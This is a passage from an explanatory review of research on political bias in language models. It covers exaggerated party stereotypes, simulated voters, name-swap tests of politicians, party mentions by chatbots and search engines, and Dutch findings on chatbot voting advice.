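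Another problem is that Jeoung and colleagues pooled answers from several decades, during which the parties moved apart. The ANES asked its question about women's role only between 1972 and 1998. A respondent in 1976 was describing Gerald Ford's party, but a model's answer about "the Republican Party" presumably reflects a more recent one. Some of the apparent exaggeration may just be change in the parties over time. Bordalo and colleagues avoided this by treating each issue in each year separately, and a repeat of the test on models could do the same.

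A better benchmark for a party is a survey of political scientists who study it. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) reviews several such comparisons. In one, by Di Leo and colleagues (2025), models given only a party's name placed it close to where experts did. In another, by Caliskan and colleagues (2025), models rated the most extreme parties as more moderate than human coders did.

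Attia and Chudziak tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on eight parties in Japan and South Korea. They took the share of each party's manifesto devoted to an issue from the Manifesto Project, whose trained coders classify manifestos sentence by sentence. When asked which of four parties stressed an issue most, the models were right 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the best fixed guess. When asked to rate how much a single party stressed the issue on a four-level scale, the models were right only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always answering "not a stated priority".

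Most of the misplacements overstated an issue's priority. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72% of cases, when the true figure was 34%. A voter who asked about Harbour and welfare might hear that welfare is a core priority, although it fills 3% of the party's manifesto. But a model that overstates the priority every party gives every issue doesn't exaggerate the differences between parties. Emphasis is also separate from stance, because two parties can write equally long chapters on immigration and want opposite things.

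The evidence that models exaggerate parties' positions is fairly weak. It is mainly about models from 2023 and 2024, and comparisons with experts suggest the opposite.

### Warning the model about stereotypes

People who learn that they are relying on a mental shortcut can sometimes correct for it. Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts based on this idea. In the first, they warned the model about representativeness before asking the question. In the second, they asked it to give reasons for its answer. In the third, they showed the model its initial answer with the same warning and asked for a revision.

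They didn't score the results with γ. They took the position that most distinguished Republicans from Democrats in the model's answers and calculated

κ = (model's ratio for that position, Republicans to Democrats) / (share of real Republicans who hold it)

A high κ means that the model ties the party strongly to a position that few of its voters hold. On the ANES questions, the average values were:

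| Model | No remedy | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

The first four models appear to improve a lot. Qwen2.5 hardly changed, and Llama 3 got worse with the warning and with the revision. Jeoung and colleagues write that κ was consistently highest without a remedy, which isn't true of Llama 3. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 both started below 17.8, the value for the survey respondents' own answers, so there may have been little for a remedy to fix.

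Even the large drops are doubtful. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added one to each count of answers. If a model places Republicans at 6 in all 20 runs and never places Democrats there, its ratio is 21 to 1. If it does the same in all of five runs, the ratio is only 6 to 1. About 37% of Republicans put themselves at 6 on the scale from liberal to conservative, so κ would be 21 / 0.37, or about 57, with 20 runs and 6 / 0.37, or about 16, with five. GPT-4's reported values on this question are 56.65 without a remedy and 16.18 with either the warning or the request for reasons. These match so closely that GPT-4 probably gave the same answers throughout, and the researchers probably ran the remedies fewer times.

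Giving models the facts seems to work better than warning them about stereotypes. When Attia and Chudziak put the correct level for every party into the prompt, exact placements rose from 22% to 96%. The test was easy, since the models only had to repeat what they had just read. Still, it suggests that a chatbot that looks up Harbour's manifesto before answering will do better than one told to beware of stereotypes.

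### The politics that models attribute to social groups

People can also stereotype by inferring someone's politics from their social group, for example by assuming that a white man must be conservative. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested eight models for such assumptions with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that the researchers admit is not scientifically validated. Each model took the quiz first as itself, then while playing personas such as a "person of white ethnicity" or a "person from Canada". The researchers measured how far the score moved on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −1 to 1.

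Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted the most: when it played a white person, its score moved 0.61 to the right on economics and 0.25 toward authoritarianism. Its economic score without a persona was −0.81, so the persona was still left of centre, at about −0.20. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash barely moved on economics with the same persona. GPT-4.1 mini moved 0.19 to the right when it played an American.

For gender, Löhr and colleagues stress that Gemini 2.5 Flash moved furthest left, by 0.38 on economics, when it played a non-binary person. But it also moved left by 0.30 as a man and 0.22 as a woman, so more than half of the non-binary persona's shift was common to all three genders. The male persona also moved further left than the female one, whereas in many Western countries today women are further left than men.

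The study has no survey data on what the groups really think, so it can't show which stereotypes are partly true and which are invented. Llama 4's economic score didn't change for any ethnicity, and Löhr and colleagues describe the Llama models as highly resistant to ethnic stereotyping. That description may be too generous, because White and Black Americans vote very differently on average, and a model that gives them identical politics has removed a real difference, which is a form of erasure. A good simulation would reproduce the difference at its true size and keep the variety within each group.

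The language of the quiz often affected a model's answers more than the persona did. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores hardly changed when it played a "French speaking person" in English, but when it was given the quiz in French, they moved 0.24 to the right on economics and 0.22 toward authoritarianism.

### Simulated voters

Researchers and companies increasingly use models in place of survey respondents. They write a *persona*, a short description such as "You are a 45-year-old woman and a strong Republican", and ask the model to answer as that person would. This tests exaggeration more cleanly than asking the model about parties, because researchers can compare the simulated voters with real ones.

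Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, ran the test on recent models. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans who had taken part in surveys. Then they compared the simulated answers with the real ones:

- The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as in the real surveys.
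- Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.
- The spread of opinion within each party was 41% to 91% of the real spread.
- Answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated.

Real Harbour voters might agree about rail fares but disagree about the army, immigration and abortion, while the simulated ones would agree about nearly everything. These results show both parts of stereotyping, since the models make voters within each party too similar and the parties too different from each other.

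The party gap can be compared roughly with Jeoung's figures. If a model pushes both parties outward by the same γ, the distance between them grows by a factor of 1 + 2γ, so a gap 1.4 to 2.2 times too wide corresponds to a γ between 0.2 and 0.6. This is less than GPT-4's 0.89, but the party-gap estimate is more convincing evidence of exaggeration because the mismatch between parties and voters doesn't affect it.

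GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, had the most extreme result on all four measures. Bang and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't lessen with scale in the models they tested. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other two models answered each question separately. Seeing the questions together may have made its answers more consistent. Bang and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol on only one survey, of 622 people recruited online. Still, there is no sign that newer models exaggerate less.

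The errors may be larger for one party than the other. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three recent models predicted how individual Americans would answer a question on vaccine safety. The average error for Republicans was 1.4 times the error for Democrats with GPT-5.4 mini, 2.1 times with Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's predictions were also shifted furthest toward scepticism, which suggests that it predicted vaccine scepticism for too many Republicans. The differences between groups were smaller on a second question.

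Models can also exaggerate how much voters associate with people from their own party. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared social networks generated by models with what people report about their contacts. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B gave Democratic voters too many Democratic contacts and Republican voters too few Democratic contacts, and larger models were no more accurate.

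### Where the hostility comes from

Simulated partisans can be too hostile as well as too uniform. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) built personas from participants in the 2020 ANES and asked models to rate both parties from 0 to 100. The simulated voters preferred their own party by 15 points more than the people they represented did. All the simulated Democrats and Republicans called the other side hypocritical, selfish and mean. The ANES has no comparable questions about traits, but real people are surely not unanimous.

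The researchers then removed lines from the personas to see which ones were responsible. The original personas included statements such as "You hate Donald Trump" for anyone who had rated him at 10 or below. Without these love and hate statements, the ratings of the parties matched the survey. But the insults continued, and became less frequent only when the researchers also removed the line giving the person's party. Adding a harmless interest ("You love soccer") did not change the political hostility.

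No version matched real voters on every measure. With all the explicitly partisan lines removed, 46% of simulated Democrats and 22% of simulated Republicans were willing to follow someone from the other party on social media. An earlier study of Twitter found that 33% of liberals and 20% of conservatives did so, although it covered only people who followed politicians. In that version, the simulated voters' feelings about the parties were also milder than those in the survey. These figures are for GPT-4o mini, an old model, but Michailidis and colleagues report consistent results for three others, including GPT-5.4 mini.

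Part of the caricature therefore comes from whoever writes the prompt. The model plays someone who rated Trump 8 out of 100 in a single interview as a person who hates him in every conversation. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that models treat each line of a persona as an instruction, whether or not the real person cares much about its subject. The same could happen when a user asks for a short story about "a typical Harbour voter", since party is the only detail the prompt gives about the character.

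Telling a model to avoid stereotypes helps only superficially. Bang and colleagues tried reminding models that real people often hold mixed views, inventing life stories for the personas, and making the models' answers more random. With Qwen, these changes made the simulated public look more varied mainly by making each persona less consistent. When asked the same question twice, these personas switched sides 15% to 18% of the time, compared with 8% of real people interviewed ten days apart, so the added variety didn't make them more realistic.

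Their solution was to give each persona a few lasting quirks, such as being somewhat more conservative on climate policy than most people who share their politics. Personas who seldom followed politics were given more quirks, because political scientists have found that such people are less ideologically consistent. The resulting personas switched sides 7% of the time, and their views on different issues were connected about as loosely as real people's. The method worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol, which applied each quirk too uniformly. It also needs survey results for calibration, so it is suited to researchers and would be of little use to somebody chatting about an election.

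An exaggerated portrayal can still be more accurate than what the user already believes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products, and a chatbot playing a Republican gave a far more accurate picture than their own guesses. The topic was mild, and the result might not hold for abortion or immigration.

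## Do models judge politicians by name instead of by evidence?

Researchers can compare a model's description of Harbour voters with a survey of those voters. They can't check its judgement of Marrow this way, because a survey can show how many people think she is corrupt but not whether she is. Some studies of individual politicians ask a model which leader has a given trait. Others give the model the same text under different names and record whether its judgement changes.

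### Asking which candidate is most corrupt

The biggest study of direct questions is now mainly of historical interest because all its models date from before July 2024. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost every day from July to November 2024. Some questions asked which presidential candidate best fitted each of 27 descriptions, such as "most likeable" or "most American".

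The models answered in their own words, so the researchers used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. It gave each answer five scores from 0 to 1, for how strongly the answer pointed to Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden, somebody else or nobody in particular. The researchers then dropped the last two scores and rescaled the other three to add up to 100.

Trump scored high on "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", but also on "charismatic". Harris scored high on "compassionate" and "honorable". Biden had left the race two days before the questions began, yet he scored higher than both on "diplomatic", "collaborative", "pragmatic" and "principled". Trump and Harris scored about the same on "trustworthy", "competent" and "qualified".

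All three candidates had middling scores on "weak" and "fragile", despite months of news coverage about Biden's age. Cen and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the models not to attach these words to candidates. Models refused to name anyone for "weak" more often than for most other traits, which fits that explanation. The similar scores may therefore reflect caution more than a judgment that the candidates were equally strong.

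Models often avoided naming a candidate. For every trait, more than 40% of the score went to somebody else or to nobody. The paper's introduction and detailed results differ on which models did this most. The introduction ranks OpenAI's GPT models first, Anthropic's Claude models second and Google's Gemini models last. In the detailed results, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus avoided an answer most often, while Perplexity, which searches the web, did so least, followed by GPT-4o. The developer was a poor predictor of how often a model avoided an answer, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were near opposite ends of the range.

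Cen and colleagues also compared the two weeks up to Harris's nomination on 5 August with the three months after it. Biden's share fell for almost every trait. His share of "charismatic", "likable", "compassionate", "diplomatic" and "weak" went mostly to Harris, while his share of "competent", "decisive", "qualified" and "trustworthy" went mostly to Trump. The comparison can't show what Biden's withdrawal did, because he had withdrawn before either period began. Also, eight of the 11 models in these averages had no internet access and couldn't have learned of the nomination. Their answers could change only through developers' updates or for reasons nobody has identified, and several of these models did shift on 3 September without any announced update.

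Even if a model always gave the same answer, the reason for it would be hard to identify. Suppose a model names Trump as the most corrupt candidate. It may be drawing on his record, which includes a May 2024 conviction in New York for falsifying business records. It may be repeating the most common opinion in its training text. Or it may associate the word "corrupt" with his name so strongly that it would give the same answer whatever he had done. All three would produce the same answer, and the question contains no evidence about the candidates that a researcher could hold constant while changing the names.

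### How the name-swap test works

The name-swap test solves this problem by putting the evidence in the prompt and changing only the name. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran the test on 16 models and collected 1.9 billion judgements. About 784 million of these were about politicians, and the rest were about countries and companies.

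Each test sentence has an X in place of a politician's name and is meant to contain enough evidence to determine the right label. In one task, the model labels an ethical problem as a minor lapse, a conflict of interest or something that requires investigation. For the sentence "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties", the right label is "conflict of interest", whoever X is. In the other three tasks, the model labels the motive behind a policy, the quality of someone's leadership, or the tone of a sentence towards a politician. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task.

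Each sentence has to suit any politician. A sentence about signing a particular treaty would be false for almost all of them, and the model might react to the error instead of the name. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the test, rejected sentences that contained specific events or unique job titles. In the newer version, the researchers told GPT-5.1 to leave out real places and events.

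They then put each of 984 politicians' names into every sentence. They chose people who often appear in the news, balanced the sample by ideology and country, and used each politician's party to place them on a scale from far left to far right.

To score the answers, the researchers gave each label a weight. A minor lapse counts as 3, a conflict of interest as 2 and "requires investigation" as 1, so a higher number is better for the politician. The raw score, s, is the average weight according to the model's own probabilities:

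s = sum of (weight × probability) over all labels

Suppose that with Marrow's name in the sentence, a model gives "minor lapse" a probability of 5%, "conflict of interest" 80% and "requires investigation" 15%. Her raw score is 3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.15 = 1.90. If the average for all 984 names is 2.00 and the standard deviation is 0.10, her normalised score is

δ = (s − average for all names) / standard deviation = (1.90 − 2.00) / 0.10 = −1

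Her score for each task is the average δ over its sentences, and her overall score is the average of the four task scores. A positive score means the models treat her name better than the average politician's.

In this example, the model still chooses the correct label for Marrow, "conflict of interest". A politician can therefore have a negative score even if the model labels every sentence about them correctly.

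The formula also hides the size of the shift. If the average were 2.000 and the standard deviation only 0.001, a raw score of 1.999 would also give −1. So the final score mostly measures how consistently a name shifts a model's judgement in one direction.

### Which politicians score better

The main gaps for politicians were as follows:

| Comparison | Average scores | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
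| Centrist, centre-left and left-wing against right-wing and far-right | 0.040 and −0.052 | 0.961 |
| Women against men | 0.075 and −0.019 | 0.989 |
| Far-right against all others, motive behind a policy | −0.131 and 0.017 | 0.725 |
| Far-right against all others, leadership | 0.017 and −0.003 | 0.329 |

Cohen's d divides the gap between two groups by the spread of scores, and Elbouanani and colleagues count anything above 0.8 as large. A gap of 0.09 counts as large here because most politicians' scores are very close to zero. A few famous politicians score far from zero. Trump had the lowest score, at −0.87, followed by Silvio Berlusconi at −0.63 and Marine Le Pen at −0.52. Jacinda Ardern had the highest, at 0.55, followed by Alexei Navalny at 0.50 and Biden at 0.37.

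The gap in scores between women and men, 0.094, is as large as the gap between left and right. The two gaps overlap a little, because women are 30% of the left-wing and far-left politicians in the sample but only 13% of the right-wing and far-right ones. A rough calculation from the sample's make-up suggests that ideology accounts for only about 0.01 of the gender gap. The gender gap is widest on leadership, where the ten highest-scoring politicians are all women, although women are a fifth of the sample.

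A high score doesn't rule out flattering stereotypes like those in older models, which linked women politicians with words such as "lovely" and "sweet". A scale from "catastrophic" to "excellent" can't show whether a model associates a woman with authority or merely with kindness.

In the task about motives, the models leaned towards "populism" or "lobbying" and away from "public good" for far-right politicians. On leadership, however, far-right politicians scored slightly higher than everybody else. This seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that the divide between left and right persists in every task. Perhaps far-right politicians scored higher because both admirers and critics often describe them as strong leaders, but the study didn't test this.

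Few of these shifts seem to have changed an answer from right to wrong. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the names with X, the models' accuracy did not change significantly. Navalny's name was among the exceptions and lowered the models' F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by 0.03. His bias score was strongly positive, so a flattering association can evidently cause mistakes too.

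The pattern also doesn't seem to come from GPT-5.1's writing style. The researchers repeated the tone task with sentences from news articles, using GPT-5.1 to rewrite only those that revealed too much about the original politician. In the seven models they report, politicians' scores on the two sets of sentences correlated at between 0.70 and 0.98.

### Size, language and instruction tuning

Elbouanani and colleagues also compared types of model, this time pooling politicians with countries and companies. They measured the scores' average distance from zero, which was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. It was 0.203 for prompts in English, 0.085 for Chinese and 0.088 for Russian. Given how the formula works, names probably shift larger models, and models working in English, more consistently in one direction.

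Right-wing and far-right politicians scored lower in all three languages. This is consistent with the finding that models rate leaders of all kinds more favourably in Mandarin, because the formula subtracts the average, which would also rise if every name scored higher.

The result for instruction tuning is harder to trust. The paper reports an average distance from zero of 0.346 for tuned models and 0.432 for untuned ones. It gives exactly the same two numbers for how much a model's scores vary between languages, so one of the two results is probably a copying error. The numbers seem more likely to belong to the language result, because the other distances from zero in that part of the paper are all between 0.07 and 0.22. The effect size for the tuning result, 0.086, is also suspicious, since it is exactly 0.432 minus 0.346. If it is an effect size, it is negligible by the paper's own standard.

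For politicians, the untuned versions of Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3 70B scored further from zero than the tuned versions, while both versions of Llama 3 8B scored close to zero. Tuning therefore probably weakens associations with names in some models, by an unknown amount. It doesn't reverse them, since right-wing politicians score lower both before and after tuning. The less favourable treatment of right-wing names therefore seems to come from the original training text. On policy questions, by contrast, untuned models were near the centre and tuning moved them to the left.

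All 16 models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish them for anyone to run, and they date from December 2023 to April 2025. Testing GPT or Gemini on this scale would have cost too much. The models only chose labels and did not write text, such as a profile of a politician.

### The same proposal under different names

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, swapped the names of parties instead of politicians. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains arguments for it. They had each model vote for or against every motion, first with no party named and then with the motion attributed to each party in that parliament.

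Their Entity Bias Index counts a vote in favour as 1 and a vote against as 0:

index = 100 × average of (vote with the party named − vote with no party named)

If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named, but only 540 when the same motions are attributed to Harbour, Harbour's index is −6. The index would also be −6 if the model stopped supporting 100 of the motions and started supporting 40 others, so the paper's charts show losses and gains separately.

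Support fell most clearly when a motion carried the name of a right-wing party. In the Netherlands, these parties included the governing liberals of the VVD and Geert Wilders's far-right PVV, and in Spain, the conservative PP and the far-right Vox. GPT-4o mini marked down right-wing parties strongly in all three countries. The smaller models were more erratic. Mistral 7B marked down nearly every Norwegian party, and DeepSeek 7B almost every Spanish one. Llama 2 7B generally supported motions more when they came with a party's name. A Norwegian model, NorskGPT, favoured one left-wing party but marked down another, along with the main conservative party.

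These shifts show that the models were responding to something other than the proposal, though they aren't errors in the way that a wrong label is, because a motion has no correct vote. A member of parliament might also reject a good motion because a rival had tabled it, but unlike a model, she has a political career that the rival's success would hurt.

Some of the pairings were also implausible, and anyone might suspect a trick if a green party proposed a coal mine. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, an experiment on the leaders of Spain's three main parties. They removed identifying names from 1,075 of the leaders' posts on X, then showed each post with no author and under the names of Pedro Sánchez (the centre-left prime minister), Alberto Núñez Feijóo (PP) and Santiago Abascal (Vox). OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b reacted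 to the posts while playing 791 invented people with different values.

On a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (support), Sánchez's and Feijóo's names each lowered support by 0.10 on average, and Abascal's lowered it by 0.19. The drop was 0.07 to 0.09 when the named politician had written the post and 0.15 to 0.23 when the pairing was implausible. This comparison is only suggestive because the posts differed between categories, but a name-swap test may partly measure confusion if it uses texts that don't suit the names.

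The text of a post affected its score more than the name attached to it. With no author shown, Abascal's own posts had an average score of −0.35, compared with 0.47 for Sánchez's and 0.28 for Feijóo's. Those differences are several times as large as the effect of any name. About two thirds of the reactions didn't change when a name appeared.

The effect of a name also depended on the persona the model adopted. Left-wing personas marked Abascal down by 0.29 and Sánchez by only 0.05, while right-wing personas marked Sánchez down the most. Real voters behave in much the same way, so this would be a success for a researcher simulating an audience, but a fault if a user had asked for a fair summary of a post.

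### Emotions linked to Democrats and Republicans

The evidence so far suggests that models treat the right less favourably, but a study of word associations gives a more mixed picture. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) uses lists of the three words that people and models first associated with each of about 12,000 cue words, such as "dog". Each cue had 100 sets of answers. The researchers linked the words into one network for the human participants and one for each of three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku.

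The researchers then placed some "activation" on the word "democrat". At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours, with more going to those with stronger links. If "democrat" leads to "vote" and "vote" leads to "hope", some activation ends up on "hope". They did the same with "republican" and compared how much activation reached words connected with eight emotions, using almost 1,000 words for each.

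Anger, disgust, fear and sadness had stronger links to "democrat" in Llama 3's network, but to "republican" in Mistral's network and the human one. Haiku's network was close to neutral, apart from a link between "republican" and fear. Words connected with trust were closer to "republican" in all three models but closer to "democrat" in the human network.

These results are fragile. Common words collect more activation than rare ones, and the two standard ways of adjusting for this gave different answers. With one of them, opposite emotions such as joy and sadness were both associated with the same party in each network. The researchers chose the other method because its results were closer to what a theory of emotion predicts. That is understandable, but it means the choice depended partly on the results. The words are also ambiguous. Many of the human participants were British, and in Britain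 a "republican" is usually someone who wants to abolish the monarchy.

The study also has the same weakness as direct trait questions, because an association between "republican" and fear doesn't show how a model would treat a Republican when it has evidence to consider. The study does suggest that models from different developers can have opposite emotional associations with the same party.

### When a name is useful evidence

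A shift caused by a name isn't always a fault. Suppose a news report says that a politician met a donor in private. The meeting may have been innocent, and a sensible reader would be more suspicious if the politician had taken bribes before. Probability theory gives a rule for combining a record with new evidence:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

Suppose the odds of corruption are 1 to 4 for a politician with a good record and 1 to 1 for one with a bad record. If a private meeting is twice as likely when a politician is corrupt, a report of one changes the odds to 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. Those are probabilities of 33% and 67%, so the record still makes a big difference. If the report instead describes a video of the politician taking cash, which is 1,000 times as likely if the politician is corrupt, the probabilities become 99.6% and 99.9%, and the record hardly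 matters.

A fair reader should rely on a politician's record when the text is vague and almost ignore it when the text is decisive. That can still leave a small difference, such as 99.6% versus 99.9%, which a normalised score can make look large. A low score in the name-swap test therefore isn't enough to prove that a model is unfair.

The test's sentences may not point to a single correct label, either. Someone who hides business ties has a conflict of interest, but most people would also want an investigation, and the models could choose either label. The models' best average F1 score on politicians was 0.774, which suggests that many of the sentences were ambiguous. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world.

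This defence works better for individuals than for groups. Berlusconi had a conviction for tax fraud, so a model that gives him a low score is using his record. A model that gives an equally low score to an obscure member of his party is relying on a stereotype. Group averages combine both kinds of score. Yeste and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which made-up names had less effect than real ones, which suggests that models draw on what they have learned about particular people. A better test would use real politicians whose party appears in a model's training data but whose conduct does not. The higher scores for women are also hard to defend as a use of evidence, unless the women in the sample had better records than the men.

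People also use names as a shortcut. In a 2018 Austrian experiment, researchers randomly attributed statements to different parties and asked human annotators whether each statement was positive or negative. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) repeated the experiment with four models, including GPT-4o, and showed them all 200 statements under each of four party names and with no party. According to Yeste and colleagues, the party name changed how the models labeled the same statement. That may be reasonable for a remark such as "taxes will change", which probably means something different coming from a socialist than from a conservative.

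The philosopher Michele Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that ignoring the source of an argument isn't a neutral default, because people learn something when a speaker argues against their own interests. In one of his tests, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public borrowing at 0.65 out of 1 when no author was named. It raised the rating to 0.75 when the author was supposedly Christian Lindner, a politician known for strict budgets, because his change of mind suggested that the need was severe. The attribution was made up for the experiment, but the reasoning would have made sense if Lindner had changed his mind.

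In another conversation, the same model lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken of the centre-left Social Democrats. Its stated reason was that the argument didn't fit her party's usual position. So an unexpected author raised the rating of one argument and lowered the rating of the other, with no stated rule for when each should happen.

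Newer models do this too. Loi reports a larger test in which GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.64 when it came from College Republicans but only 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group. The two groups' ratings for a civil-rights argument were almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.74, so bias against CODEPINK alone doesn't explain the gap. The model seems to have marked the group down for an argument it wouldn't be expected to make, although Loi cautions that the test didn't isolate this cause.

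His remedy is to separate three questions that the models tend to merge: whether the person really said it, whether the person is credible, and whether the argument is good. Doubt about whether CODEPINK wrote something, for example, is no reason to call the argument weak.

A model's knowledge of a politician's record can also be out of date. Yeste and colleagues compared their personas' preferences with 48 monthly opinion surveys in Spain. Right-wing personas preferred Feijóo to Abascal and Abascal to Sánchez, and right-wing respondents ranked them the same way in every survey up to December 2024. Since then, the rankings have matched in only four of 20 surveys, mainly because Abascal has caught up with Feijóo. The model's training data ended in June 2024. If Marrow were cleared of wrongdoing next month, a model relying on what it had learned about her would still treat her as a suspect.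 A chatbot could reduce this risk by assessing the new report first, then describing her record separately, with dates, so the user can see how each affects the judgement.

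## Which parties models leave out or handle worse

A model can misjudge Marrow only if her name comes up, but small parties often face erasure, where a chatbot answers a question about the election without mentioning them. A model can also serve a party worse than its rivals, for example by translating its speeches badly.

### Which parties get mentioned

For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues put neutral questions to four search engines and two chatbots, ChatGPT and Copilot. They did this in the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024, and again before the US election that November. Their software typed the questions at human speed, using internet addresses in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland, Portugal and parts of the United States. The search queries included "european parliament parties", and the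 chatbot questions included "What is the best European party?" None of the European questions named a party or hinted at a preference.

The researchers counted the parties and politicians named in the headlines and web addresses on the first page of search engine results, and in the full text of chatbot answers. They sorted the European mentions into five groups, from radical left to radical right, and compared each group's share of mentions with an equal share, the seats it already held, its polling and its press coverage.

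On Google, the radical right's share of mentions was 32 percentage points above its share of seats, 30 above its polling and 17 above its share of press coverage. This implies that its share of press coverage was about 15 points above its share of seats, so press habits could account for roughly half of Google's excess over seats. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than its seats and polling would predict, but no more than the press did. It mentioned the Greens more than most of these baselines would predict. Mentions of the mainstream parties and the radical left fell below the baselines, but the differences were not statistically significant.

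The chatbot results come from only 128 European answers from 2024 models. The researchers counted mentions of parties but didn't record whether those mentions were favorable. A more serious problem for studying erasure is that they counted only parties that already had seats in the European Parliament, so a new party could have been missing from every answer without affecting the results.

In the United States, the search engines mentioned the two main parties about equally often and the chatbots seldom named either, so the researchers also looked at which issues came up. On Google, 83% of the issues were ones that mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% when the economy is excluded. ChatGPT's choice of issues was closer to the public's priorities. A list of "the most important issues" can thus help a party without naming it.

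Which candidates a chatbot mentions may also depend on its sources. States United found that Wikipedia was the main source for chatbots' answers about candidates in 2026. Many minor candidates have no Wikipedia article, so a chatbot that relies on Wikipedia will tend to leave them out.

### Advice on how to vote

Erasure has the most direct consequences when someone asks a chatbot which party to vote for. Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's supervision of AI, tested such advice. It compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online questionnaires that match voters to parties (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025, *AP warns*).

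The Dutch privacy watchdog gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, according to Euronews (2025). In more than 56% of cases, the top recommendation was either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Dutch News reported shares of 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA in *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

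Parliament had 15 parties at the time, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). If the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party, the top two would have come first in 2 of 15 cases, or about 13%. Their popularity doesn't explain the gap, because they won only 31% of the seats in the election that followed. Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, lists the CDA (the Christian Democrats), which went on to win 18 of the 150 seats, among the parties that the chatbots almost never put first. According to Dutch News, this happened even when a voter's views exactly matched those of such a party.

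A recommendation like this rests on a simplified picture of the parties, but it can also have an allocative effect. Suppose a voter wants cheaper rail fares and a smaller army, and Harbour's programme fits best. If the model treats the Greens as *the* party of the left, it may recommend them instead. The voter then gets a worse match and Harbour may lose a vote, even if the answer contains no insult or false statement about Harbour.

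The size of the effect depends on how many voters ask for advice and follow it. In a Dutch survey that the University of Amsterdam (2025) describes, about one person in ten said they were likely to ask AI how to vote, as did 17% of those aged 18 to 34. If one Harbour supporter in ten asked a chatbot, and half of those followed its advice to vote for another party, Harbour would lose 5% of its votes. A party with 20 seats could lose one of them as a result.

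Language models already recommend specific candidates to some voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the second round of the mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city councillor. Bass and Raman both advanced, so Raman was a stronger candidate than the advice might have suggested. But the voter had asked for a tactical choice, and Claude could reasonably have considered Bass the safer one.

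### Tests from 2026

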